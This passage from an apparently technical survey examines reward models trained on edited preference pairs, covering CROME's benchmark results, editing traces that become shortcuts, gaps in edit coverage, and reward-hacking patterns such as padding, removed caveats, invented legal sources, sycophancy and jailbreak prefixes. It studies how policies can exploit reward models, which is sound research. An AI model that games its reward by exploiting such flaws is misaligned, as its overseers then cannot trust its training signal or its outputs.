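| Qwen2.5-7B, pairwise | +1.1 | −0.8 | −3.1 | +7.0 | +1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, scoring | +2.6 | −1.1 | −1.0 | +6.5 | +6.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B, pairwise | +4.5 | −2.0 | +6.3 | +7.5 | +6.0 |
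| Gemma-2-2B, scoring | +5.5 | −2.2 | +4.3 | +9.9 | +10.0 |

Safety and reasoning scores improved in all six comparisons, but chat scores fell in five and harder chat scores in three. The headline gains come from the first row. Reinforcement learning normally needs a scoring model, however, and for Gemma-2-9B the scoring model gained less than half as much on average.

More data does not explain CROME's advantage, since RRM still averaged only 82.6% when given 50% more data, against 87.9% for CROME. CROME also beat Gemini itself, which scored 85.0% when asked directly which response was better. The reward model therefore did more than copy Gemini's judgements, although a more careful prompt might have raised Gemini's score.

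The reasoning gain did not carry over to RewardBench 2, which Srivastava and colleagues added for the ICLR version. CROME scored below both RRM and the ordinary reward model on mathematics and on following precise instructions. It beat RRM on factuality (65.3% against 55.8%) and safety (66.7% against 57.3%), and its overall score was 63.6%, compared with 62.0% for RRM.

Srivastava and colleagues also looked at RewardBench pairs in which the right answer was at least 100 tokens shorter than the wrong one. CROME was right on 83.2% of them, RRM on 67.7% and the ordinary model on 63.5%. Some of CROME's lead may be the safety gain again, because a refusal is usually shorter than a harmful answer. The paper does not give results for pairs in which the right answer was longer, so an overcorrection toward short answers would not have shown up.

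### Which ties helped

To find out what the ties contribute, the researchers trained versions of CROME with different kinds. One kind was a paraphrase. In another, called a matched tie here, Gemini rewrote the worse of two answers to match the better one's quality while keeping the worse one's style. The figures are again points above or below RRM, for the pairwise Gemma-2-9B model. The last column gives average accuracy on reWordBench, the test of harmless rewording.

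| Ties added to the quality edits | RewardBench average | Harder chat | Safety | Reasoning | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +3.5 | −7.0 | +13.5 | +7.0 | +9.2 |
| Unrelated question | +5.4 | +0.7 | +13.2 | +7.2 | +8.1 |
| Paraphrase | +3.3 | −7.6 | +13.6 | +6.8 | +9.9 |
| Matched quality | +3.4 | −5.3 | +13.8 | +4.5 | +12.5 |
| Half unrelated, half matched | +4.6 | −1.1 | +13.4 | +5.7 | +11.3 |

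The gains in safety and reasoning come from the quality edits, since they are as large without ties. The unrelated-question ties made a difference only in harder chat, where they added 7.7 points. This is probably because they train the model to check whether an answer fits the question, which helps with harder chat's answers to altered questions.

On reWordBench, the same ties did slightly worse than no ties. This is surprising, because they were meant to make the model ignore spurious features. Matched ties did best, perhaps because both answers address the question. They train the model to ignore style in relevant answers, which the unrelated-question ties don't do. Srivastava and colleagues still prefer the unrelated-question ties, because Gemini's matching was imperfect and reasoning accuracy fell. The mixed version looks like a reasonable compromise if robustness to rewording matters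 more than the RewardBench average.

### Accuracy under rewording

reWordBench had not been released, so Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt 23 of its transformations. The pairwise CROME model beat RRM on 21 of them, by 9.1 points on average. Three transformations that put a jailbreak instruction before a harmful request accounted for about 61% of the total gain, with gains of 28 to 51 points each. The median gain was 5.6 points, the same as the gain on paraphrases.

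The largest loss, 31.1 points, came from a transformation that appends the wrong program to the right one and vice versa. The added code never runs, so the ranking should stay the same. CROME's training on small errors may have led it to penalise faulty code wherever it appears, but the quality edits alone do not explain the loss, because the scoring version did not have this problem. That version improved on only 15 of the 23 transformations.

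Transformations also still reduce accuracy a great deal, and CROME loses nearly as much as the other models. From RewardBench to reWordBench, the pairwise CROME model lost 19.8% of its accuracy, compared with 21.5% for RRM and 21.8% for the ordinary model. Most of CROME's lead on reworded pairs therefore comes from its higher accuracy on the original pairs.

### Choosing and training responses

To test best-of-N selection, the researchers sampled responses from Gemma-2-9B to all 2,985 RewardBench prompts and had GPT-4 compare the responses each reward model selected. With 32 samples per prompt, GPT-4 preferred CROME's choice in 44.8% of cases and the ordinary reward model's in 21.9%, and called the rest ties. CROME's results against RRM were almost the same.

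CROME won about two thirds of the decided comparisons at every sample count, so its relative advantage did not grow under stronger selection. Its win rate rose from 28.1% with four samples to 44.8% with 32, but the ordinary model's win rate rose in proportion. Both rose because there were fewer ties, probably because the two models picked the same response less often. Best-of-32 is also mild optimisation, with a KL divergence of at most about 2.5 from the starting policy.

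A safety test gave a less favourable picture. On harmful prompts from the benchmark WildGuardTest, the share of selected responses that complied rose with N for all three reward models:

| Samples | Ordinary | RRM | CROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.8% | 32.5% | 32.2% |
| 8 | 38.5% | 38.2% | 36.4% |
| 32 | 42.1% | 41.7% | 39.4% |

CROME slowed the increase in harmfulness, and refusals of harmless requests stayed at a similar level. But responses still became more harmful under stronger selection, even though CROME scored more than 12 points higher than RRM in RewardBench's safety section.

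Neither paper trained a policy by reinforcement learning. The ICLR version of CROME adds the nearest thing to it, three rounds of DPO in which the reward model ranks four new responses to each prompt. The AlpacaEval results were:

| Reward model | Length-controlled win rate | Plain win rate | Mean length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.4% | 77.7% | 3,572 |
| ODIN | 41.5% | 38.5% | 1,866 |
| RRM | 56.2% | 79.6% | 3,774 |
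| CROME | 59.9% | 78.5% | 3,445 |

CROME had the best length-controlled win rate, but RRM had a slightly higher raw win rate. The policy trained with RRM also wrote longer responses than the one trained with the ordinary reward model, whereas in the RRM paper's DPO experiment its responses were 29% shorter. The two experiments used different preference data and numbers of training rounds, so RRM's effect on length seems to depend on the setup.

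CROME's policy wrote only 4% less than the ordinary model's. Its responses were apparently better, but the reward model seems to have kept much of its preference for length in relevant answers. The unrelated-question ties do not directly address that preference.

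## When the traces of editing become a shortcut

In most sets of edited pairs, a model edits only the rejected response. The editing model may favour certain words, write more smoothly than the policy, leave an awkward join around an inserted sentence, or make its change in the same place every time. Each of these traces predicts the label, so a reward model can learn that edited text is worse without learning to detect the flaw the edit introduced, such as a false date or padding. A trace that the reward model can use this way is called a corruption artifact.

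### Why the trace is easier to learn

Suppose the linear model has a third feature for traces of editing, so that the score is a·quality + b·length + c·trace. A subtle inserted error lowers quality by only 0.2 units, while the rewriting adds one unit of trace. Both versions are equally long, so the difference vector (correct minus corrupted) is (0.2, 0, −1). Training starts with a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0 and stops when the model gives the correct version a 95% chance of being better.

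The natural test pair has an equally subtle error but no rewriting, and its wrong answer is half a unit longer. The last two columns show the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer.

| | Quality weight a | Trace weight c | Edited pair | Natural pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 50% | 38% |
| Trace on the rejected side only | 0.57 | −2.83 | 95% | 40% |
| Trace on both sides | 14.7 | 0 | 95% | 92% |

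In the second row, the model ranks every edited pair correctly but still ranks the wrong answer higher in the natural pair. The difference in trace is five times the difference in quality, so c moves five times as fast as a. Without the trace, the model needs 26 times as many training steps to reach σ(m) = 0.95. Once it reaches that level through the shortcut, the factor 1 − σ(m) is only 0.05, so more pairs of the same kind change a and c very little.

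The strength of the trace depends partly on how much text the rewriter produces. *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) had a language model judge whether course reviews were real or synthetic. The judge was right 93% of the time on whole reviews but only 60% on single sentences, where guessing gives 50%. Changing one number should therefore leave a fainter trace than padding a whole answer. But the judge was not trained for this task, and a reward model trained on thousands of edits by one rewriter may learn to use fainter traces.

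Small edits also leave traces. Howard and colleagues cite a negative film review that minimal edits made positive. The edited review praised a "loose collection of intelligible analogies", a phrase few reviewers would write. Their looser rewrites read more naturally but contain more of the rewriter's own prose.

Some reward models already react strongly to rewriting. In *ExpertGenQA* (2025), a language model rephrased synthetic questions to sound more human without changing their content. A public reward model scored the rephrased questions much higher than the originals, and even higher than questions written by experts. During training on corrupted responses, such a model would at first rank many of them too high, and the large errors would quickly push it towards penalising the rewriter's style.

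### Evidence from preference training

The closest direct tests use pairs whose two sides come from different writers. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, used DPO to train six language models on safety data. They then measured how often the trained models gave in to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get harmful answers. The table averages their results over the six models:

| Who wrote the responses | How the researchers chose the label | Successful attacks |
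|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and the model in training | GPT-4o's response always wins | 54% |
| Eleven models, including GPT-4o | A reward model picks the best and worst | 22% |
| The model in training | A reward model picks the best and worst | 14% |

When GPT-4o wrote every chosen response, the training loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, and a linear classifier could separate the chosen responses from the rejected ones with almost no overlap. The models had apparently learned to recognise GPT-4o's writing instead of safe behaviour. General benchmarks would not have revealed the problem, because these models did about as well on them as the others.

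The rows differ in more than who wrote the responses. The first design includes no check that GPT-4o's response is the safer one, and DPO may work better on text that the model being trained could have written. Still, the second row suggests that mixing writers does much less harm when the label doesn't depend on the writer.

Wang and colleagues also tried to remove the traces they could identify. They paired the dataset's preferred responses with Llama-2-7B's own responses, and attacks on the trained model succeeded 51% of the time. The success rate was 49% when they matched the average lengths, 60% when they removed leftover formatting, and 53% when they matched relevance. The model was probably using cues that nobody had identified.

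A similar shortcut appears in data that people labelled. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance*, examined 1,625 pairs of descriptions of the emotions in video clips, written by seven AI systems. A simple classifier identified which system wrote a description 99.5% of the time. A regression given only each description's length and the system that wrote it scored 65.8 out of 100 at predicting the annotators' choices. Fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter judges, some of which also received the video, mostly scored about 67.

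In 552 of the pairs, the annotator preferred the description from the system that usually lost. The trained judges chose the usual winner in 63 to 80% of these. Always choosing the system that usually won would match the label in only 66% of all pairs, whereas in edited pairs where the chosen response is left untouched, the source of each response predicts the label every time.

Corruptions can also work as intended. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used simple rules to corrupt numbers and symbols in solutions to grade-school maths problems. Adding these corruptions raised the reward's AUROC, a measure of how well it separates good solutions from bad ones, from 77% to 85%. Its calibration error also rose, from 22% to 31%, so its confidence became less reliable. The rules don't add a writer's style, which may be why the reward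 learned something useful, although a corrupted equation can still look odd.

### When the edits cover only some quality features

Even edits without a stylistic trace can mislead a model if they always change the same aspect of a response. Joshi and He analysed a linear classifier for data with several quality features and some spurious ones. If the editor reverses each label by changing only the first quality feature, every other feature appears equally often with both labels, so the classifier gives them no weight, including the other quality features.

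The harm depends on how much of the quality signal the edits cover. In their simplest case, quality and spurious features are equally informative. If p is the share of the quality signal in the edited features, their definitions give these errors on test data without the spurious correlation:

error without edits = 1/6, error with edits = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

With p = 0.3, the edits raise the error from 0.17 to 0.27, and with p = 0.8 they lower it to 0.06. At p = 0.5, the error is the same with or without the edits. Joshi and He put this break-even point at about 0.77, which does not follow from these definitions. With either value, edits that cover too little of the quality signal increase the error.

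They tested this on a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Each training set had 1,400 examples, and the edited sets contained 700 originals and 700 edits of a single type. The columns show accuracy on edits of each type:

| Training data | Inserted words | Replaced words | Changed negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited examples | 74.9% | 75.2% | 69.3% |
| Inserted words | 79.3% | 67.8% | 55.0% |
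| Replaced words | 68.6% | 79.7% | 66.0% |

Each kind of edit helped on its own test but hurt on the other two. Replacing whole phrases, a broader type of edit, generalised better. Mixing more types also raised accuracy on an outside dataset, even when the number of examples stayed the same. Just collecting more edits helped less, and beyond about 2,000 examples, unedited data did better.

The human edits also strengthened a bias in the original data, where contradictions tended to contain words such as "not". On a test where a negation word is irrelevant, accuracy fell from 57.5% with unedited data to 49.6% with edited data. An error inserter that often adds "not" could similarly lead a reward model to give lower scores to negative sentences.

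Joshi and He's finding that classifiers neglect unedited features applies only partly to reward models trained on preference pairs. Features that the edit leaves unchanged cancel out within a pair, so training on that pair doesn't push their weights towards zero. But edited pairs can still reduce how much the model learns about these features from other pairs. Suppose the better answer in a natural pair is one unit more accurate and one unit clearer. If both weights are zero, the gradient raising the clarity weight is 0.5. If training on inserted errors has already raised the accuracy weight to 4, that gradient is only 0.02, because the difference in accuracy is already enough to rank the pair correctly. The finding applies more directly to process reward models, which learn from separately labelled steps, much as a classifier does.

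### Edits that miss a context or fall short

An editor can also leave gaps by guessing what a text means. Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022), in *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, give the example of a classifier that should judge whether a product review is helpful, regardless of whether the reviewer liked the product. In the example, 90% of reviewers are straightforward. The other 10% are sarcastic and sound positive about products they dislike and neutral about products they like.

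An editor who sees a positive-sounding review assumes that the reviewer is straightforward and writes a negative-sounding version. This assumption is right 90% of the time, but the editor never writes a neutral version, so the classifier learns to treat positive and negative versions alike and may still treat a neutral one differently. Mouli and colleagues prove that when an editor guesses only the most likely context, the model never learns to ignore more variation than it would if the editor considered every context, and sometimes learns to ignore less. They recommend giving the editor several likely contexts.

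Reward models have the same problem, because the pairs cover only the versions of a flaw that the editor writes. An editor asked for flattery may nearly always add gushing praise. The reward model would then learn to penalise gushing praise but could still reward quiet agreement with a mistaken user.

Feder and colleagues show why more edits from the same editor don't fix such faults. For their classifiers of hospital notes, they bound the error when writing style no longer correlates with the diagnosis. With N original notes, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

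error ≤ error on the augmented data + √(log(1/δ)/N) + D + λ

D is the average distance between the generated notes and the notes that other doctors would have written. λ is the extra error of the classifier that best fits the generated notes. At δ = 0.05, the square-root term falls from 0.055 with 1,000 notes to 0.005 with 100,000. D and λ stay the same because every additional rewrite has the same faults. The bound is an upper limit, so the actual error may be lower.

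Imperfect edits can still be useful. In a simulation, Feder and colleagues' edits moved the spurious feature only about a fifth of the way to its target, but training on them still beat the alternatives. In an experiment with restaurant reviews, having a language model simply write more examples lowered accuracy from 64% to 62%, while having it rewrite reviews with similar ones as a guide raised accuracy to 75%.

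### Checking for traces

Developers can use five checks, some on the finished reward model and some when they build the pairs.

| Check | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier sees one response without its partner | Traces that this classifier can find | Traces that only a stronger model can find |
| The rewriter makes a harmless edit as a placebo | A general penalty on edited text | Traces of the instruction to do damage |
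| Another rewriter makes the test pairs | Reliance on one rewriter's habits | Habits that rewriters share |
| The rewriter improves as many responses as it damages | Editing in itself as a sign of the worse response | Different traces from improving and damaging |
| The rewriter works on both sides | The rewriter's general style as a cue | Traces of the instruction to do damage |

A classifier that sees one response alone should be given its style but not its content, because otherwise it might succeed by noticing the inserted error. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which presents a benchmark of synthetic response pairs, trained one classifier on the frequencies of words such as "the" and "of", and another on measures such as sentence length and punctuation. The classifiers scored 61 to 65%, which the paper treats as evidence against a stylistic shortcut. The same scores would be less reassuring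 for training data, because reward models learn to favour length even though length predicts the label no better than this in natural pairs.

*HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark of false citations, defines a shortcut in advance as exploitable if a classifier using surface features beats always guessing the more common label by 5 points. Its own classifier beat that baseline by 4.6 points, just under the threshold. The paper also warns that finding no significant difference between synthetic and real errors does not show that they are equivalent, since it had only about 5 to 20 real examples of each type.

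An automatic search can look for cues that nobody thought to test. *UNMASK* (2026) ran one on RewardBench 2 and found that markdown headers help predict the label in the factuality section, while apologetic refusals help predict it in the safety section. Someone still has to judge whether such a cue is a shortcut, because refusing may be the right answer to a harmful request.

Cutting responses short is a cleaner test when the pairs were made by inserting errors. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) found that reward models trained on only the first 40 to 50% of each response did nearly as well as those trained on full responses. In natural pairs, this may only mean that good answers start well. But a response with one inserted error should match the original up to the error. If a classifier can predict which response has the error from only the text before it, the rewriter has changed something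 else too.

A placebo edit is a harmless paraphrase by the same rewriter that produces the corrupted responses. Suppose a reward model prefers the original to the corrupted version in 95% of pairs, and to the paraphrase in 90%. Most of its apparent skill then comes from penalising rewritten text. Lu and colleagues counted a success when their prompt decoder favoured a good response over a stylistic rewrite by GPT-4o-mini. It did so about 80% of the time, and 87.7% after training with augmented responses. A decoder that had only learned to recognise and reject GPT-4o-mini's writing could have scored just as well.

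The placebo should change about as much text as the corruption, in similar places. Developers should also run it before training, because Malik and colleagues found that reward models score text from their own base model slightly higher, so the result may not start at 50%. Developers can also add placebo edits to the training data as ties, which pushes the trace weight c back towards zero.

**Testing with another rewriter.** *Preference Instability in Reward Models* trains a detector for rewrites that reverse a reward model's preference. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, so the detector might have learned to recognise GPT-4o's writing. To check, the researchers also tested it on paraphrases by Claude and on stock phrases that were not in its training data. This check takes little work, but it may miss a detector that relies on edits both language models make, such as correcting typos or smoothing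 out clumsy sentences.

Srivastava and colleagues improve rejected responses as well as damaging chosen ones, so edited text wins some pairs and loses others. With equal numbers of each, the training pushes on c, the weight given to traces of editing, cancel when c is zero. Filtering can upset this balance. If a baseline model gives high scores to the rewriter's fluent style, it already ranks the improved responses correctly, so the filter drops those pairs and keeps more of the damaged ones. Developers should therefore count both kinds after filtering. *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) had 52,540 pairs in its raw data with a poor response on the rejected side, sampled from these to get a more even training set of 11,346 pairs, and tested on human preferences.

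Varying the type of damage helps with the narrower problem that a reward model may learn to detect one artificial flaw. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) uses seven kinds of flawed reasoning for this reason, each making up 11 to 16% of the flawed examples. Chi and Wang likewise reduce the share of errors that their templates produce too often. Variety doesn't remove a trace that all the types share, and a single type can still have a recognizable trace of its own. In *Correct Is Not Enough*, the wordy but empty solutions are more than four times as long on average as any other type.

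**Rewriting both sides.** *Personalized RewardBench* used another language model to paraphrase every response. The accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 points, so these models did not depend much on the original wording. Both responses in each of Bharadwaj and colleagues' test pairs also had GPT-4o's style, so a blanket penalty on that style cannot explain why their retrained models chose jargon and vagueness less often. The models might still have recognised how GPT-4o responds to an instruction to add jargon, because the training edits used similar instructions.

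In training, rewriting both sides has two drawbacks. The rewriter may correct the inserted error, and the reward model is trained on less text in the policy's own style.

A large gap between edited and natural errors does not by itself prove that a model relies on a trace. The gap that Wu and colleagues found on Sudoku could come from a trace or from inserting errors at steps that are easy for the model. The checks help a developer decide whether to change the rewriter or move the errors.

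## Exploits outside the list of edits

The list of edits, called the perturbation family, contains only the changes that somebody thought of, and a policy can exploit features outside it. Checking whether the edits left traces doesn't show whether the list is long enough.

For a linear reward model with weights w, the loss on the edited pairs depends only on the score gaps w·d₁ to w·dₙ, where d₁ to dₙ are the difference vectors of the n edit types. Changing w in any direction orthogonal to all n vectors leaves the loss unchanged. With ten edit types and a hundred features, the edited pairs therefore constrain at most ten directions out of a hundred. A neural network may generalise from the edits to features they never touched, but minimising the loss does not guarantee this.

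### A feature that no edit touches

Suppose the score is

r = a·quality + b·length + u·confidence

where confidence means an assured tone. In every natural pair, one response is a unit better, a unit longer and a unit more confident than the other, and labellers choose it 90% of the time. The best-fitting score gap is log 9, or 2.20. If all weights start at zero, training divides this gap equally among them. The developer then adds ties between short and long responses with the same quality and tone.

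| Training | Quality weight a | Length weight b | Confidence weight u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural pairs only | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Natural pairs and length ties | 1.10 | 0 | 1.10 |
| Natural pairs, then fine-tuning on length ties alone | 0.73 | 0 | 0.73 |

In the second row, the natural pairs still require a gap of 2.20, so quality and confidence make up the part of the gap that length contributed before. The reward for a confident tone rises by half. In the third row, that reward stays the same because the fine-tuning pairs do not differ in confidence.

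The weight grows because length and confidence always occur together in this example. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyses classifiers that rely on several shortcuts, the equivalent of spurious features. If the shortcuts vary independently among examples with the same label, removing some of them does not change the weights on the others.

Subtracting length from a finished reward model's score has the same limit. *Reward Bias Substitution* shows that subtracting one feature's fitted contribution leaves the fitted weights on all other features unchanged, at least on the audit distribution (the fixed set of responses used for testing).

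### When removing one shortcut causes new errors

Removing a shortcut can also make a reward model wrong where it used to be right. Suppose the model gives quality a weight of 2, confidence 3 and length 1.5, and the better of two responses is one unit higher in quality and length but one unit lower in confidence. The better response scores higher by 2 − 3 + 1.5 = 0.5. After the edits remove length from the reward, it scores lower by 1, because length had been offsetting the error from confidence.

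A better response that is both shorter and less confident loses by 2.5 before the correction and by 1 after it. Alavi proves that worst-case accuracy never falls as edits cover more shortcuts, though accuracy on particular groups of examples can fall.

The same theory suggests that a developer does not need to cover every shortcut, as long as the weight on quality exceeds the combined weights of the shortcuts that remain. But each shortcut in this theory is either present or absent, whereas a policy can keep making its tone more assured until even a small weight on tone outweighs quality.

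Gaps in the list also make mislabelled edits more harmful. Suppose quality matches the label in 95% of examples and each uncovered shortcut matches it in 80%. By Alavi's formula, quality outweighs the shortcuts if fewer than 50% of the edits are mislabelled when the list covers every shortcut, fewer than 17% when it misses one, and fewer than 1% when it misses two. In a test on composite photographs of birds, edits covered the background but not a watermark. Mislabelling 5% of the edits lowered accuracy on the worst group from 93.4% to 63.4%.

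### What strong reward models still favour

Some exploits that rarely appear on lists of edits are easy to find. Fein and colleagues tested five public reward models, including the leader on RewardBench 2 at the time. The first two columns show the share of problems in the earlier maths experiment in which the correct answer beat the wrong one. The last two cover confidence and sycophancy.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Verbose correct answer | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | User's wrong answer preferred |
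|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 24% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 31% |

The four newer models all penalise length, by between 7.5 and 25 points.

To test for overconfidence, the researchers began answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". When correct answers were hedged this way, the models' accuracy at choosing them over wrong answers stated directly fell by an average of 22.6 points. The models also usually preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer with the hedge. On maths questions, Skywork-Llama-8B chose the hedged version less than 1% of the time.

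The sycophancy column covers only questions that the model got right when the user made no suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models preferred it in 24 to 63% of cases.

The order of the options in the prompt also affected accuracy. On maths questions, Skywork-Llama-8B was 24 points more accurate when the correct option came first than when it came last. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the gap was only 2 points.

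Finally, the reward models gave higher scores to certain writing styles. Fein and colleagues measured how probable each response was under each of ten language models compared with the other nine. All five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.37. The average strength of the correlations across all ten language models was only about 0.1. These correlations come from natural responses, so the higher scores may partly reflect quality.

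Fein and colleagues did not train on edited pairs, so their results show what a list of edits might need to include, not what such training fails to fix. Hedging is easy to add to the list, but the direct version should be preferred when the answer is right and the hedged version when it is wrong. Answer order is a property of the prompt, so the developer would have to reorder the options and keep the preference label. A model's style is harder to cover, because any model used for rewriting would add its own style.

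The researchers' own remedy is to find a direction in the reward model's internal representation that separates, say, hedged answers from direct ones, and remove it. This cut the average penalty for hedging from 22.6 points to about zero without lowering accuracy on RewardBench 2. It also reduced the length penalty, and helped with answer order in some models. It worked badly for agreement. In AllenAI-Llama-8B, it made wrong suggestions on maths questions more successful (89%, up from 76%) and correct ones much less successful (28%, down from 96%). The researchers did not try to remove the preference for particular models' styles this way, because they expect it to have many sources.

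### Thirteen patterns in RewardHackBench

A general list of edits could easily miss failures that arise in expert work. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduced RewardHackBench, which has 1,203 pairs of good and flawed answers across 13 patterns. For 784 pairs on law and compliance, two New York attorneys drafted or revised the questions and good answers. GPT-5-mini then added one flaw to each answer while keeping its length and structure, and three law students reviewed the results. The other 419 pairs come from LLMBar.

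Eight reward models scored the good answer higher in 67.5 to 84.1% of the test pairs. The results varied much more by pattern:

| Flaw | Average of eight models | Lowest model |
|---|---|---|
| Caveats removed | 60% | 21% |
| One element of a legal test missing | 62% | 46% |
| Answer to a similar but different question | 67% | 45% |
| Citations that do not support the point | 71% | 46% |
| Invented cases or statutes | 77% | 34% |
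| Burden of proof reversed | 97% | 87% |

Removing caveats such as "likely" or "in most cases" caused the models to err most often. This looks like the preference for confidence that Fein and colleagues found, here appearing in realistic prose. Training on edited pairs that penalise vagueness might strengthen this preference, because a caveat also makes a sentence less definite. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not test whether it does.

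The weak points also differ between models. The largest model correctly ranked 98% of the pairs with invented sources, while the smallest correctly ranked 34%. A list of edits based on one reward model's failures may therefore suit another model poorly.

### Fine-tuning compared with editing the last layer

Liu and colleagues compared two remedies. The first fine-tunes the reward model on 157 benchmark pairs mixed with three or five times as many general pairs. The second, HARVE, changes only the final layer, which computes the score as w·h, where w is the layer's weights and h is the network's last internal representation.

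For each model, HARVE takes the three or four legal patterns with the lowest accuracy on the training pairs. Within each pattern, it uses only the pairs that fooled the model and averages the difference in h between the flawed and the good answer. It then reduces the part of w that lies along these directions:

w_new = w − αPw

P projects w onto the space that the directions span, and α sets the strength. At α = 1, differences along those directions no longer affect the score.

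Averaged over the eight models, the good answer scored higher in these shares of pairs:

| Patterns | Original | Fine-tuned (5:1 mix) | HARVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three or four that HARVE targeted | 62.3% | 69.6% | 86.2% |
| All others | 79.9% | 82.1% | 80.9% |

HARVE did much better than fine-tuning on the targeted patterns. The paper's summary gives a gain of 21.1 points, but its results for individual models average 24. On the other patterns, fine-tuning did slightly better. HARVE made three of the eight models worse on these patterns, although the paper states that all eight improved.

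The comparison puts fine-tuning at a disadvantage because Liu and colleagues kept the final layer frozen and spread their 157 pairs over eight legal patterns, which left far fewer pairs per feature than Bharadwaj and colleagues used.

HARVE also overcorrects by design. Liu and colleagues chose an α above 1 for every model, and it reached 2.5 for RM-Mistral. At 2.5, a change along one of these directions that used to raise the score now lowers it by 1.5 times as much. The benchmark would not detect any resulting harm, because the flaw is always in the worse answer. Accuracy on the hard pairs of RM-Bench rose by a median of 3.7 points, but Liu and colleagues also considered RM-Bench results when choosing α. They did not train a policy against any of the edited models.

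### Whether training on some edits protects against others

The coverage problem would matter less if a reward model trained on a few kinds of edit learned to ignore superficial changes in general. Some results suggest that this happens. Training on paraphrases made Wu and colleagues' models more robust to other kinds of rewording, and CROME beat RRM on most of the transformations in reWordBench.

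These tests are fairly close to the training edits, since most reword a readable answer or add to it. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* tested slightly more distant cases. Its corrections, fitted to free-text warnings and endorsements, also reversed most of the errors caused by editorial notes with entirely different vocabulary. They worked less well on paraphrases by a rewriter not used for fitting.

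*Reward Auditor* (2025) found that reward models vulnerable to one broad class of perturbation tend to be vulnerable to another, though the link depends on the subject area. This does not show that training against one perturbation protects against the rest, because better reward models may be more robust to everything.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, provide a comparison with ordinary training data. They trained a language model to propose reasons why a reward model prefers one response to another. To test a reason, they add the proposed behaviour to the lower-scoring response, remove it from the higher-scoring one, and check whether the scores change as predicted. For the reward model FsfairX, 48% of the trained model's proposals passed in both directions, compared with 36% of GPT-4o's.

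From 50 response pairs, this method found six suspicious preferences in RM-Mistral. They include padding, polished wording, repetition of the user's details and firmer phrasing, such as "You should expect" instead of "You can expect". The researchers then had GPT-4o add these behaviours to rejected responses and fine-tuned three reward models on the resulting pairs. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on equally many general pairs. The table gives accuracy on RewardHackBench:

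| Reward model | Original | General pairs | Edited pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| RM-Mistral | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-1.7B | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |

General pairs alone gave 60 to 71% of the improvement. Without this comparison, researchers could mistake the benefit of more data for transfer between edits. The edited pairs added some improvement, including on the two patterns of faulty legal reasoning, which none of the six edits targets. On those patterns, however, their advantage over general pairs was only six or seven out of 140 test pairs for FsfairX and RM-Mistral, and the Skywork model showed no advantage.

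Alavi found no transfer in a more controlled test. An image classifier learned to tell cats from dogs in pictures with eight artificial shortcuts, such as a coloured border or a tint, and edits covered four of them. Accuracy fell by an average of 42.4 points on pictures where only some of the other four pointed to the wrong animal. The loss may be unusually large because the network started from scratch and the shortcuts were much easier to learn than the animals. A reward model has a better chance of generalising because it starts from a language model that already represents meaning.

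Alavi's language experiment is more encouraging. Training on 12 families of rewrites raised accuracy from 59.0% to 64.7% on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed so that common shortcuts fail. Selecting among the families worked no better than using all of them, which is evidence for a broad list of edits.

The reward model's own failures can also guide the choice of pairs. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) reports that its method, REFORM, made reward models more robust than RRM did under four types of perturbation. REFORM enlarged the training set by 10%, while RRM made it eight times as large.

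Other exploits differ much more from the flaws that the usual edits introduce. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) finds that reward models built on Llama and Gemma favour different values, even when both are trained on the same preference data. Edits that insert errors or add padding do not address a reward model's preference for certain values.

The high-scoring gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found is even further from the edits described so far, which turn one readable answer into another. Adding random strings as rejected responses would probably help little, because random strings already score low.

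The table below lists the main exploits alongside the edits meant to remove them. All of its evidence comes from fixed test responses, which cannot show habits that a policy develops during training.

| Exploit | Edit that targets it | Evidence of removal |
|---|---|---|
| Padding | Padded version rejected, or a short and a long version tied | Preference for length fell, but Kim and colleagues' model was left near chance on most tests |
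| Irrelevant text | Two answers tied under an unrelated question | CROME gained 7.7 points on harder chat |
| Flattery | Praise added to the rejected response | Preference fell by 8 points, with no better agreement with people |
| Jargon and vagueness | Either one added to the rejected response | Disagreement with people fell by 17 and 23 points |
| Lists | List added to the rejected response | Preference fell by 10 points, with no better agreement with people |
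| False facts and faulty reasoning | One error inserted | Several studies found better detection of natural errors, but Wu and colleagues' models missed many |
| Sensitivity to wording | Paraphrases tied | The accuracy lost to rewording roughly halved in chat |
| Overconfidence | Hedged and direct versions, labelled by whether the answer is right | Not tested with edited pairs; Fein and colleagues removed the average penalty by changing internal representations |
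| Answer order | Options reordered in the prompt, with the label kept | Not tested with edited pairs; the same method helped some models |
| Preference for one model's style | No clean edit known | None |
| Missing caveats and invented legal sources | One flaw added to an expert's answer | Fine-tuning raised accuracy on the weakest patterns from 62% to 70%, and HARVE raised it to 86% |
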